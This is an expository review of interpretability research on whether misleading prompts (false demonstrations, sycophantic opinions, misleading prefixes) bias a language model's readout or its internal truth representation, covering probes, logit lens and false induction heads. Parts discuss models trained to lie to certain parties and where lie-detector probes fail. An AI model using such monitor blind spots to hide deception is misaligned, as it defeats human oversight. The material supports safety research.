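# Whether Prompt-Induced Biases in Language Models Arise at the Output Readout or in Internal Truth Representations

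## What would it mean for a prompt to bias the readout and not the representation?

A large language model takes a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It answers a factual question by continuing the prompt, so anything in the prompt can affect the answer, including material irrelevant to the facts.

In a toy task from *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), the prompt lists objects with their categories, such as "onions: plant/vegetable" and "hockey: sport", and ends with a new object for the model to label. When the listed labels are correct, the model labels a beet as a vegetable. When tomato, garlic and kale are all labeled "sport", the same model tends to call the beet a sport too. Across fourteen ordinary text classification datasets, the average accuracy of GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter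 model from 2021, fell from about 66% with correct examples to about 37% with consistently swapped labels.

The model's internal state may still represent the beet as a vegetable, with the error arising only when the model turns that information into an answer. Or the examples may have changed the internal state itself, so that no trace of "vegetable" remains. The difference matters in practice because a monitor that inspects the model's internal state can correct a misleading answer only if the right information is still there.

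False examples are one of several prompt features that shift answers. Label bias is a preference for one answer label regardless of the question's content. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, put the string "N/A" in place of a film review, and GPT-3 still rated it 62% positive. Recency bias is a pull towards labels near the end of the examples. In the same experiments, three positive reviews followed by one negative review led a small GPT-3 model to answer "negative" nearly 90% of the time. Sycophancy is a pull towards an answer the user suggests. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, added a user's wrong opinion ("I believe the right answer is B") to multiple-choice questions, and seven models sided with it in 64% of cases on average. Numeric anchors are irrelevant numbers that pull an estimate towards themselves, such as the slot-machine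 readings that Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, placed before unrelated factual questions.

### The parts of a transformer

All these models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token position and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. After the last layer, the vector at a given position is

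h = token embedding + sum of attention-head outputs + sum of feed-forward outputs

where the token embedding is the vector with which the position started.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head at the last position, where the answer forms, can draw on every earlier position, which is how the examples in a prompt influence the answer. Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time. *UniBias* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) treats the output of such a layer as a weighted sum of vectors fixed in training, so a prompt can change the weights but not the vectors.

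A last step, the unembedding, turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W_U · LayerNorm(h)

Here h is the residual stream at the last position, LayerNorm rescales it to a standard size, and W_U is a matrix with one row per token. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

The additive structure of the residual stream makes a readout-only bias possible. The stream has hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues point out that information written into some of them persists unless a later layer deletes it. A head can therefore add "sport" to the stream without removing "vegetable". Both can be present in different directions, and the answer depends on how strongly each contributes to the logits.

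### Two senses of "readout"

Training fixes W_U and the LayerNorm parameters, so a prompt can affect the answer only through the final hidden state, h. Two prompts that produced the same h would produce the same probabilities.

For a yes/no question the point has an exact form, which Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, give as a proposition. Let u be the row of W_U for "YES" minus the row for "NO". If the model may choose only between these two tokens, its answer is the sign of a single number, the margin:

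m = u · LayerNorm(h)

Because the unembedding is the same for every prompt, a biased prompt can flip the answer only by moving the final vector along u.

A prompt cannot bias the readout in the narrow sense, where "readout" means only the unembedding. It could do so in a broad sense that also includes late components that write answer-token scores into the residual stream, because those components respond to the prompt. In Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, Zhou and colleagues found an attention head in the middle of the network that gave most of its weight to the last example in the prompt, regardless of which answer was right, and raised the score of that example's label. A prompt that only activated such heads would bias the readout in the broad sense and could leave the rest of the state unchanged.

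Calling the readout "late" is imprecise, because a component's depth alone doesn't reliably show whether it belongs to the readout. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, models a judgment as two lenses in series, one that encodes a text in the internal state and one that reads this state out into an answer. He compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training mostly altered the second lens. Yet for one of the judgments, whether a human or an AI had written a text, the altered weights were largely in the early layers of the two models where he could trace them. This result concerns training, not prompts.

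An experiment therefore has to find out at which layer a biased prompt moves the state, and in which direction. The state may move along the direction that separates the answer tokens, or along one that separates true claims from false ones.

### What the instruments measure

A linear truth probe looks for the second of these directions. A researcher collects statements whose truth is known, records the model's activations at one layer while it processes them, and fits a logistic regression:

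truth score = w · h + b

The vector w is the truth direction, and the score is the probe's log-odds that the statement is true. A related method, contrast-consistent search, finds such a direction without truth labels. High probe accuracy shows that a simple classifier can recover truth from the activations, but not that the model uses the same information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reviews the earlier evidence for this gap between what a probe can recover and what the model uses.

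*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that a probe on the model Minerva-7B distinguished true premises from false ones with an accuracy of 0.77. On 25 prompts where the model suppressed the true answer, removing the probe's direction from the activations never restored that answer, while removing the direction of the false answer token restored it on 11.

What a probe measures also depends on the prompts used to fit it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game in which a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe fitted there could be tracking either. One version of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, had learned through reward training to lie to every rival. On its conversations with rivals, the ally-fitted probe scored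 0.006 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true bit was therefore still recoverable, although the prompt stated it outright and the probe may have picked up a stored copy of it.

The logit lens looks along the answer-token directions. It applies the final formula to the stream after an intermediate layer ℓ:

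logits at layer ℓ = W_U · LayerNorm(h_ℓ)

The logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. Halawi and colleagues regard a correct answer under the lens as stronger evidence than a successful probe, because it shows that the answer lies along a direction the model later decodes from. Failure under the lens is harder to interpret. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that information later layers depend on may never appear as a top-ranked token. Intermediate features may also occupy different subspaces from those of the final layer, so *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) uses the tuned lens, a variant that learns a correction for each layer.

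Unlike probes and lenses, which only observe the model, ablation changes its computation. The experimenter sets a component's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and checks how the answer changes. If wrong answers become rarer, the component was helping to produce them. The method is somewhat crude, since zeroing an output can put later layers into states that never normally occur, and other components sometimes partly compensate for the loss.

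Activation patching makes a narrower change by copying an activation from one run into another. For the beet, the experimenter would save the activations from a run with correct examples, then repeat the run with false examples, replacing one activation with its saved counterpart. If the right answer returns, that activation is sufficient to restore it, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Copying an activation from the false run into the correct one tests whether the activation it replaces is necessary to maintain the right answer. The two tests can give different results. Suppose two heads each copy the label "sport" strongly enough to decide the answer. Repairing only one in the false run leaves the answer wrong, but corrupting either one in the correct run produces the error.

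### One wrong answer, three internal histories

Suppose a model must judge a true claim and may answer only "True" or "False". The difference between the two logits is the log-odds of "True", and a log-odds of m corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−m)). If the log-odds is +2 under a neutral prompt (a probability of 0.88) and −1 under a biased prompt (a probability of 0.27), the biased prompt has shifted the log-odds by −3.

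The table lists three ways this could happen, assuming researchers have already fitted a truth probe on suitably varied prompts and then left it unchanged.

| Under the biased prompt | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal truth score | +2 | −1 | none forms |
| What sets the output | late components add −3 | the truth score itself | cues in the prompt |
| Output log-odds | −1 | −1 | −1 |
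| Truth probe | stays at +2 | falls to −1 | no signal; chance level over many claims |
| Logit lens | "True" leads in the middle layers, "False" at the end | "False" leads as soon as an answer appears | "True" never leads |

From outside, the cases are identical. They are also harder to tell apart from inside than the table suggests.

In case A, the probe stays at +2 only if the late push of −3 has no component along the truth direction, but the two directions may overlap. For a logical reasoning task, Villuri and colleagues found a cosine of 0.19 to 0.26 between the direction separating valid from invalid conclusions and the direction separating "YES" from "NO", where 0 would mean no overlap and 1 the same direction. A probe at the final layer may therefore register part of the push, so it is safer to take the reading before the late components act. The lens can also make case A look like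 case C, because it will show no early lead for "True" if the model carries the truth score along some other direction until the last layers.

Case A also comes in two versions, which need different corrections. Suppose a false claim starts at −2 and a true one at +2. If the prompt adds −3 to every claim, the false claim ends at −5 and the true one at −1. The output still ranks them correctly, and adding 3 back restores both scores. Swapped labels instead push true claims down and false claims up. The false claim then ends at +1, above the true one, and adding a constant to every score can't fix the ranking. In signal detection theory, the statistics of yes/no judgments, the uniform push is a shift in criterion, whereas damage to the ranking is a change in sensitivity.

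The results of *Not Just RLHF* (2026) look like case B but could also fit case A. The experimenters fitted a probe on neutral multiple-choice questions, froze it, and applied it to prompts that put the model under social pressure. The most effective prompts presented a jury's verdict for a wrong answer as the output of a tool, and the model chose that answer almost every time. The frozen probe picked the right option in 0.5% of cases, where guessing would give 25%. A score so far below chance means that the activations now pointed systematically to something else, as in case B. But on neutral questions the right option is mostly also the one the model is about to choose, so the probe may have been tracking the choice, as in Jayabahu's game. Telling the two cases apart would require a probe fitted on prompts where the true answer and the expected answer differ.

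Wang and colleagues report a result that fits case C. When the prompt contained a user's wrong opinion, the logit lens never showed a strong preference for the right answer in Llama 3.1 8B, although one developed in the middle and later layers when the opinion was absent. This doesn't prove case C, because the lens can miss information that is present in the model. Stronger evidence would be the failure of probes at every layer, including probes fitted on the biased prompts themselves. Probes would also have to succeed on neutral prompts, since otherwise the model may simply be unable to do the task. Villuri and colleagues saw such a failure when they asked a small model to follow a long path through a grid. Even with no misleading context, their probe reached only 0.58, where chance is 0.5.

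### The three answers on offer

One answer, which generalises case A, is that the bias enters late, through components that write answer tokens, and leaves the truth representation intact. Halawi and colleagues began from a conjecture of this kind, that a model given false examples represents the right answer internally while imitating the wrong one.

The prompt may instead change the representation itself. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a factuality direction in Google's Gemma 3 and followed it through role-play conversations. For questions about the conversation's topic, the factual answers ended up on the non-factual side. Answers to general science questions stayed roughly where they were.

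The most radical answer is that no prompt-independent truth representation exists. Under a neutral prompt, a probe would then find something closer to the answer that the situation calls for, which usually matches the truth because training rewards factual replies. Lampinen and colleagues raised this possibility after an instruction to treat the day as "opposite day" reversed their first factuality direction. They refitted the direction with opposite-day prompts among the training data, but it still reversed in conversations. If this answer is right, there is no unbiased credence, or graded degree of belief, for a better readout to recover.

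## Do truth probes stay accurate when a prompt misleads the output?

The claim that a misleading prompt can change a model's answer but leave its representation of the truth intact goes back largely to one probing method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced CCS, which needs no labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They intended it for cases where a model has learned to write falsehoods that human raters cannot spot.

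### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS relies on the fact that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be the right answer to a clear-cut question. The experimenter first pairs every question with each answer, which gives a contrast pair such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). The model reads each text separately, and the experimenter records its hidden state at the last token, φ(x⁺) or φ(x⁻).

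The two states differ in at least two respects. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, CCS subtracts from each state the average of all states with the same ending:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

A linear probe then turns each normalised state into a number between 0 and 1, where σ is the logistic function:

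p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b)

Training chooses θ and b to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would meet that condition without learning anything, so the confidence loss pushes the smaller number towards 0. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.2 to the "No" text. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05, compared with 0.25 for the probe that always gives 0.5.

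For the final prediction, CCS averages the two estimates of "Yes":

p̃ = ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

In the example, p̃ is 0.85, so the prediction is "Yes". This does not settle whether p̃ is really a probability. The losses do not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities on each test set and kept the better one.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' calibrated outputs. A probe trained on truth labels reached 83.7%. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with prompt wording. Each dataset had about nine differently worded prompts, and the standard deviation of accuracy across them averaged 3.2 percentage points for CCS and 6.1 for the calibrated outputs. Part of this advantage may arise because each CCS probe was trained on all of a dataset's wordings together,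 while the model answered under each wording separately.

### The misleading-prefix experiment

To mislead the models, Burns and colleagues put a series of incorrectly answered questions before each prompt. According to these answers, Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955, telescopes work by "eye beams" and the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates its context should then answer the real question wrongly, even if it has the right answer internally.

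The table gives accuracy in percent without and with the prefix. It includes T0, which Burns and colleagues left out of their averages because its training had covered most of the datasets.

| Model | Calibrated output | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 → 65.6 | 62.1 → 62.2 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 → 75.5 | 78.5 → 75.4 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 → 59.2 | 61.7 → 61.2 |
| T5 | 58.8 → 56.0 | 71.5 → 73.2 |
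| UnifiedQA | 80.4 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 83.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 → 88.2 | 77.6 → 75.0 |

The method became known for its result on UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. UnifiedQA's output lost 9.5 points while the probe gained 1.7. No other model's output lost more than 3 points, and two improved. On DeBERTa, the probe lost more than the output did. The evidence that a probe can stay accurate when a prompt misleads the output therefore comes from a single model.

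Unlike most models in this literature, UnifiedQA has both an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the answer. The robust probe used the encoder's last layer. When Burns and colleagues fitted CCS to the decoder's states instead, the misleading prompt lowered its accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as the output's. The drop therefore seems to arise after the encoder, which fits a bias at the readout only if the whole decoder counts as the readout.

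The two probes observed different computations, so even that reading needs some care. For the encoder probe, the experimenters gave the encoder the question and a proposed answer, and gave the decoder an empty string. For the decoder probe, they gave the encoder only the question and the decoder the proposed answer. The encoder result therefore shows that the encoder's states still distinguished right answers from wrong ones when its input included a proposed answer, but not that the right answer was present in the encoder while the decoder was producing a wrong one.

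### What the 9.5 points consist of

A constant preference for one label cannot explain the prefix's effect on UnifiedQA's predictions. Burns and colleagues compared the difference between the two label scores with a threshold chosen so that half the predictions went to each label. A constant preference would shift every difference and the threshold by the same amount, so no prediction would change.

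Normalisation also removes label bias from the probe's inputs. CCS computed the averages μ⁺ and μ⁻ separately for each prompt wording, so subtracting them removes anything that a prompt adds equally to all "Yes" texts. The experiment therefore does not test the effect of label bias, because both sides of the comparison had already removed it.

The remaining effect is a change in how the questions rank against one another. With the prefix, the score difference separated questions whose right answer was "Yes" from the others less well, which in signal detection terms is a loss of sensitivity. This loss may not come from imitating falsehoods, because Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with *correct* answers had a qualitatively similar effect. They suggested that the prefix may simply have been unlike the model's usual input. For film reviews, the prefix lowered the probabilities of "positive"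 and "negative" and filled the list of most likely next words with irrelevant ones, many of them numbers. The score difference may simply be noisier when the model is unlikely to write either word.

Two further choices limit what the probe's stability can show. The experimenters chose which end of the probe counted as "true" by which choice scored better, so its accuracy could never fall below 50%. If the prefix had made true and false statements exactly swap places along the truth direction, the reported accuracy would have been the same. They also seem to have refitted the probe on prefixed text, because they say the prefixed runs used the same setting as the main experiment, in which CCS learns from a dataset's own prompts. A refitted probe can show that the information is still recoverable, but not that it is still in the same place.

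### When the prompt contains someone's opinion

Truth is not the only property that a statement and its negation cannot share. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the CCS losses fit any yes/no property of a question equally well. Take an arbitrary property h, for instance whether the question has an even number of letters, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now define a probe by

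p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h

The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence loss is min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The probe therefore achieves the lowest possible loss, but its averaged prediction is h, which is unrelated to the answer.

A second theorem shows that any trained probe can be changed to match any other way of sorting the questions into two groups, without changing the total loss. The change replaces p with 1 − p for both texts in each pair where the probe and the other sorting disagree. The theorem uses a slightly corrected, symmetric version of the confidence loss. These results establish only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express most of them, and training may never find them. The probe that CCS finds depends on which feature stands out most in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of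 Knowledge* (2024) observes that normalisation removes the most prominent difference within a contrast pair, and that CCS then implicitly relies on the next most prominent one being knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this assumption with film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. In one experiment, they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to chance (50%) for CCS and two other unsupervised methods. The two other methods sorted the prompts by the inserted word instead. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, did the same.

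Another experiment used text that resembles an ordinary sycophancy prompt. It introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, gave the review, and said that Alice thought it was positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised probes now predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment of the review poorly. An instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, showed an equally clear effect only when the text stated Alice's opinion several times in emphatic terms. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matched the one in Alice's statement, rather than anything like a belief of Alice's.

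In a subtler version, Alice never gave an opinion on the text being classified. She had answered earlier examples correctly except those about companies, which she got wrong on purpose because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would have given. The other unsupervised methods mostly predicted the correct topic.

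These experiments undermine CCS as a way of finding the truth, but they don't show that Alice's opinion overwrote the truth in the activations. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the activations, the points split first by Alice's opinion and then, within each group, by the review's actual sentiment. Logistic regression with truth labels also continued to work well in all their experiments. The activations still encoded the sentiment, but an unsupervised method has no labels to show which of the two distinctions is the sentiment and which is the opinion.

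### Probes fitted with truth labels

Researchers can train a probe with labels only on questions whose answers people know, and they usually do so in contexts where the model answers honestly. The useful test is whether the probe stays accurate in contexts where the model answers wrongly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models for this test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight base models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve datasets. Each of the 96 fine-tuned models answered correctly if the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and made a systematic error if the name was "Bob".

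The errors followed their own rules rather than simply reversing the truth. In the addition task, a model in a Bob context accepted a sum if its first digit was one too high, so it would call 21 + 34 = 65 true and 21 + 34 = 55 false. The experimenters fitted probes in Alice contexts and applied them unchanged in Bob contexts. Only the Bob contexts, where the model gave wrong answers, could show whether a probe had learned to track the truth or the model's upcoming answer.

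They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, and expressed it as the share of a gap:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe fitted to the truth in Alice contexts. The floor is the AUROC, measured against the truth, of a probe fitted to Bob's wrong answers in Bob contexts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. In a harder version, the probe was trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. Its AUROC was 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about 75% of the gap.

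CCS did worse, with 66% in the main test and 54% in the harder one. Training it on all the data, including Bob's contexts, reduced its share in the harder test to 15%, even though its supposed strength was the ability to use unlabelled data. One advantage over the supervised probes was that it rarely switched to tracking Bob's errors.

In the middle layers, probes trained in Alice contexts usually tracked the truth in Bob contexts, but in later layers they sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe came close to its best performance on Alice's questions, a rule that requires no examples of the model's errors. The later layers still contained information about the truth, since a probe trained on truth labels in Bob contexts scored 0.862 at the final layer, compared with 0.867 for Alice. It seems that the direction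 a probe learns from honest answers no longer reliably indicates the truth in late layers, although some other direction still does.

This is the best early evidence that a truth representation can persist while the output is wrong, and it covers far more models than the UnifiedQA result. But the errors were unusual because fine-tuning had taught each model both the right and wrong answers, with a name to switch between them, so training favored keeping both available. A model misled by its prompt has had no such training. The probes were also sensitive to format. When Mallen and colleagues varied the wording of Mistral 7B's questions, the average share recovered in the harder test fell from 63% to 41%. CCS dropped from 67% to about zero, while logistic regression on contrast pairs lost only 4 points.

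### Tests since 2024

More recent work supports the claim that a linear probe can often recover the truth under a misleading prompt if its training data separated truth from what normally accompanies it, such as the answer the model is about to give.

False examples alone seem to reduce a good probe's accuracy very little. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to simple factual statements and applied them to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, each paired with a right or wrong answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes performed almost identically whether all five preceding examples were correct or the last three were wrong. Halawi and colleagues likewise found that false examples have little effect on a model's early layers. But the test shows only that the probes could judge answers supplied to them. Bao and colleagues did not report whether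 the false examples misled the model's own answers, so the examples may not have caused any errors. They also found that some models lack a consistent truth direction. In Llama-2-7B, probes fitted to affirmative statements failed on negated ones in all six topics tested.

A prompt can also move a probe's reading without reversing it. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed premises before statements and measured how the probe's score changed. For Llama-2-7B, a logistic probe fitted without premises gave science answers an average score of 0.50 alone, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones. Relevant evidence should affect the score, but unrelated premises and premises made of random characters shifted it by about as much on average. Fitting the probe on texts with premises roughly halved this effect. Schouten and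 colleagues found no layer at which a probe was both accurate and unaffected by the premises.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared truth directions with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. In four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, the two directions were nearly perpendicular in the early layers and closest in the middle layers, though they never coincided. A passage that contradicted what the model had learned in training rotated the direction more than one that agreed with it, and in three of the models the angle grew again in the later layers. This pattern would help explain why the quirky-model probes transferred best from the middle layers. However, Adarsh and colleagues obtained each direction by telling the model to support or refute a statement, so the direction may partly reflect the instruction.

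Many existing probes failed in the most demanding test, which had models play characters with false beliefs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters playing fifteen characters, including a flat-earther and a Ptolemaic astronomer. They kept only questions that the models answered correctly in their ordinary role as assistants, then ran eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception on the answers. Failures were especially common when the true and the false answer both appeared under the same character's prompt, so that the prompt gave no clue to which was which.

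To find out what the probes had been tracking, von Klinski and colleagues built three datasets in which truth ran against one of its usual companions:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contained wrongly answered examples and a scoring rule that rewarded false answers, so that a false answer became likelier than the true one.
- **A character's belief.** The prompt stated that a character privately believed something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to express that belief.
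- **Compliance.** The true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false answer obeyed it.

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three and was also the best at separating true from false answers under the characters' prompts. Its success suggests that much of the earlier probes' failure came from their training data, and that the models still represented the difference between true and false while playing a character who denied it. The likelihood test is the closest of the three to the misleading prefix of 2022, but improves on it because the prompt was shown to favour false answers.

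Some apparent reversals come from the choice of label. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), the probes predict the answer the model has been told to give. If the instruction is to lie about a true statement, the label is "False". High accuracy under such an instruction shows that the coming answer can be read from the activations, but it does not show whether the truth can be read from them too.

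Refitting can also create a reversal. In a simpler version of the secret-bit game, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fourteen differently worded instructions about lying to rivals. When he fitted a new probe to the honest conversations under each instruction, its AUROC on the dishonest ones ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings had inverted the truth representation. A single probe, fitted under another instruction and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all fourteen. Under the wording where the two probes differed most, both were perfect on honest conversations, but on dishonest ones the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986.

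Freezing a probe does not guarantee accuracy either. Jayabahu fitted probes on prompts that stated the bit. Those probes scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, although probes refitted on that task reached 1.000. Accurate probes also did not give control over the answer. In the version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to every rival, adding the direction fitted on both kinds of conversation to the residual stream produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000, even when the added vector was longer than the stream's typical vector.

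## At which layer do false demonstrations change the answer?

Halawi and colleagues followed a model's own answer through the network, whereas truth probes usually classify statements that an experimenter supplies. They began each prompt with demonstrations (solved examples of the task) that had either correct or false labels, and used the logit lens to decode an answer after every layer. If false demonstrations act only through late components, the decoded answer should be correct up to some layer and wrong after it.

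### The false-label experiment

The experiment covered eleven models of 410 million to 20 billion parameters and fourteen datasets, for tasks such as sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and topic classification. For each model and dataset, Halawi and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts with up to 40 demonstrations each. They compared correct labels with three misleading kinds:

- Permuted labels follow a fixed wrong rule. If one sports article carries the label "Business", they all do.
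- Random labels bear no relation to the inputs.
- Half-correct labels are an equal mix of correct and permuted ones.

With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 0.28 lower with permuted labels than with correct ones. The gap was 0.15 for random labels and 0.12 for half-correct labels.

These figures are calibrated accuracies. In a two-class task, an answer counts as right if the model gives the correct label a higher probability for that input than for the median input in the dataset. A constant preference for one label therefore cannot explain the gap, just as it could not in the misleading-prefix experiment. On datasets with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the label that the false rule gives about twice as often after 40 demonstrations as it did at the start, so its errors were not simply random.

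### Where the curves separate

With correct demonstrations, the accuracy of the decoded answer tended to rise from layer to layer. With permuted labels, accuracy followed the same curve at first, then fell. Halawi and colleagues call the point where the curves separate the critical layer, which they formally define as the first layer where the gap between the two accuracies reaches half its final size.

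In GPT-J, the curves separated between layers 13 and 14 of 28 on all but two datasets. The critical layer was around layer 9 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B, between layers 13 and 17 of 32 in Llama-2-7B, and between layers 10 and 13 of 44 in an instruction-tuned GPT-NeoX-20B. False demonstrations therefore start to change the answer near the middle of the network or earlier.

Halawi and colleagues call the decline that follows "overthinking", because stopping the computation early would have given a better answer. GPT-J's answer after layer 16 was more accurate than its final answer on all but one dataset, and Llama-2-7B's answer after layer 19 was more accurate on all fourteen. Random and half-correct labels produced similar curves. The pattern depends somewhat on the prompt's wording. Under false demonstrations, accuracy rose and then fell with ten of fifteen templates for the same film-review task,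 but not with four others. The remaining template gave poor accuracy even with correct demonstrations.

The researchers tested which late components lower accuracy by removing everything after a chosen layer, only the attention heads after it, or only the feed-forward layers after it. The chosen layer was 16 in GPT-J, 30 of 48 in GPT2-XL and 32 of 44 in GPT-NeoX. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

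| Model and labels | Full model | Without late layers | Without late attention heads | Without late feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, permuted | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J, correct | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT2-XL, permuted | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT2-XL, correct | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-NeoX, permuted | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| GPT-NeoX, correct | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

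Removing GPT-J's late layers recovers about 10 points under permuted labels and loses 1.5 points under correct ones. Removing only the late attention heads has almost the same effect, while removing only the late feed-forward layers has almost none. The damage in the late layers therefore comes mainly from heads that attend to the demonstrations.

The other two models give weaker support. GPT2-XL gains 2.7 points without its late layers and 4.1 without its late heads. GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three, gains 0.9 points in one case and loses 0.8 in the other, both within the margin of error. When the experimenters cut GPT-NeoX earlier, after layer 27, it beat the full model on 14 of 16 tasks. Its late layers may therefore do some harm, but there is no sign of a recovery like GPT-J's.

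Even in GPT-J, the late layers account for less than half of the accuracy gap. With permuted labels instead of correct ones, the full model is 28 points less accurate, and the model cut at layer 16 is 16 points less accurate. Some of the gap may arise because correct demonstrations improve the answer, rather than because false ones damage it. Either way, the state at layer 16 already depends on which labels the prompt contained.

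### False induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a token has occurred before, the head attends to the token that followed it and makes that token more likely to come next. Halawi and colleagues suspected that some late heads do something similar for inputs of the same class, even when the tokens differ. When the model has to classify "beet", such a head would attend to the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", all "sport", and copy "sport" into the answer.

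They call this a false induction head and require three properties of it. The head must concentrate its attention on the labels in the demonstrations. It must favor labels that follow inputs of the same class as the new one, and it must raise the probability of the labels it attends to. A prefix-matching score measures the first two properties together. For a head h, a new input x and demonstration labels yᵢ,

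PM(h) = Σ_same Att_h(x, yᵢ) − [1/(L − 1)] · Σ_other Att_h(x, yᵢ)

Here Att_h(x, yᵢ) is the head's attention from the new input to the i-th label, and L is the number of possible labels. The first sum runs over demonstrations of the same class as x, the second over all others. In the vegetable task L is 3. A head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels after vegetables and 0.1 on the other labels scores 0.6 − 0.1/2 = 0.55. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the labels of a balanced prompt scores 0 because the two terms cancel.

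The scores were low in the early layers of each model and rose around the critical layer. This is only a correlation, so the experimenters zeroed the outputs of GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of its heads. Under permuted labels, the gap between correct and false demonstrations shrank by 38.9% on average, while accuracy with correct demonstrations fell by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely narrowed the gap and widened it on some datasets. The experimenters chose the five highest-scoring heads using only the toy vegetable task, but removing them narrowed the gap across real datasets, which suggests that these heads play a general role.

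Halawi and colleagues checked the third property by applying the logit lens to each head's output alone. On average, the five heads raised the logit of the false label by 6.5 more than that of the correct one. For random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04. The lens rescales each head's output before decoding it, so the 6.5 figure shows the direction of the heads' effect but not its size.

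Removing the heads helps less when the prompt is less consistent. With half-correct labels, it closed only 15% of the gap on average, and on SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs, the gap grew by about 20%. Under permuted labels, the remaining 61% of the gap could come from components that the score did not pick out. Halawi and colleagues note that the side effects of zeroing the heads may also hide part of the benefit.

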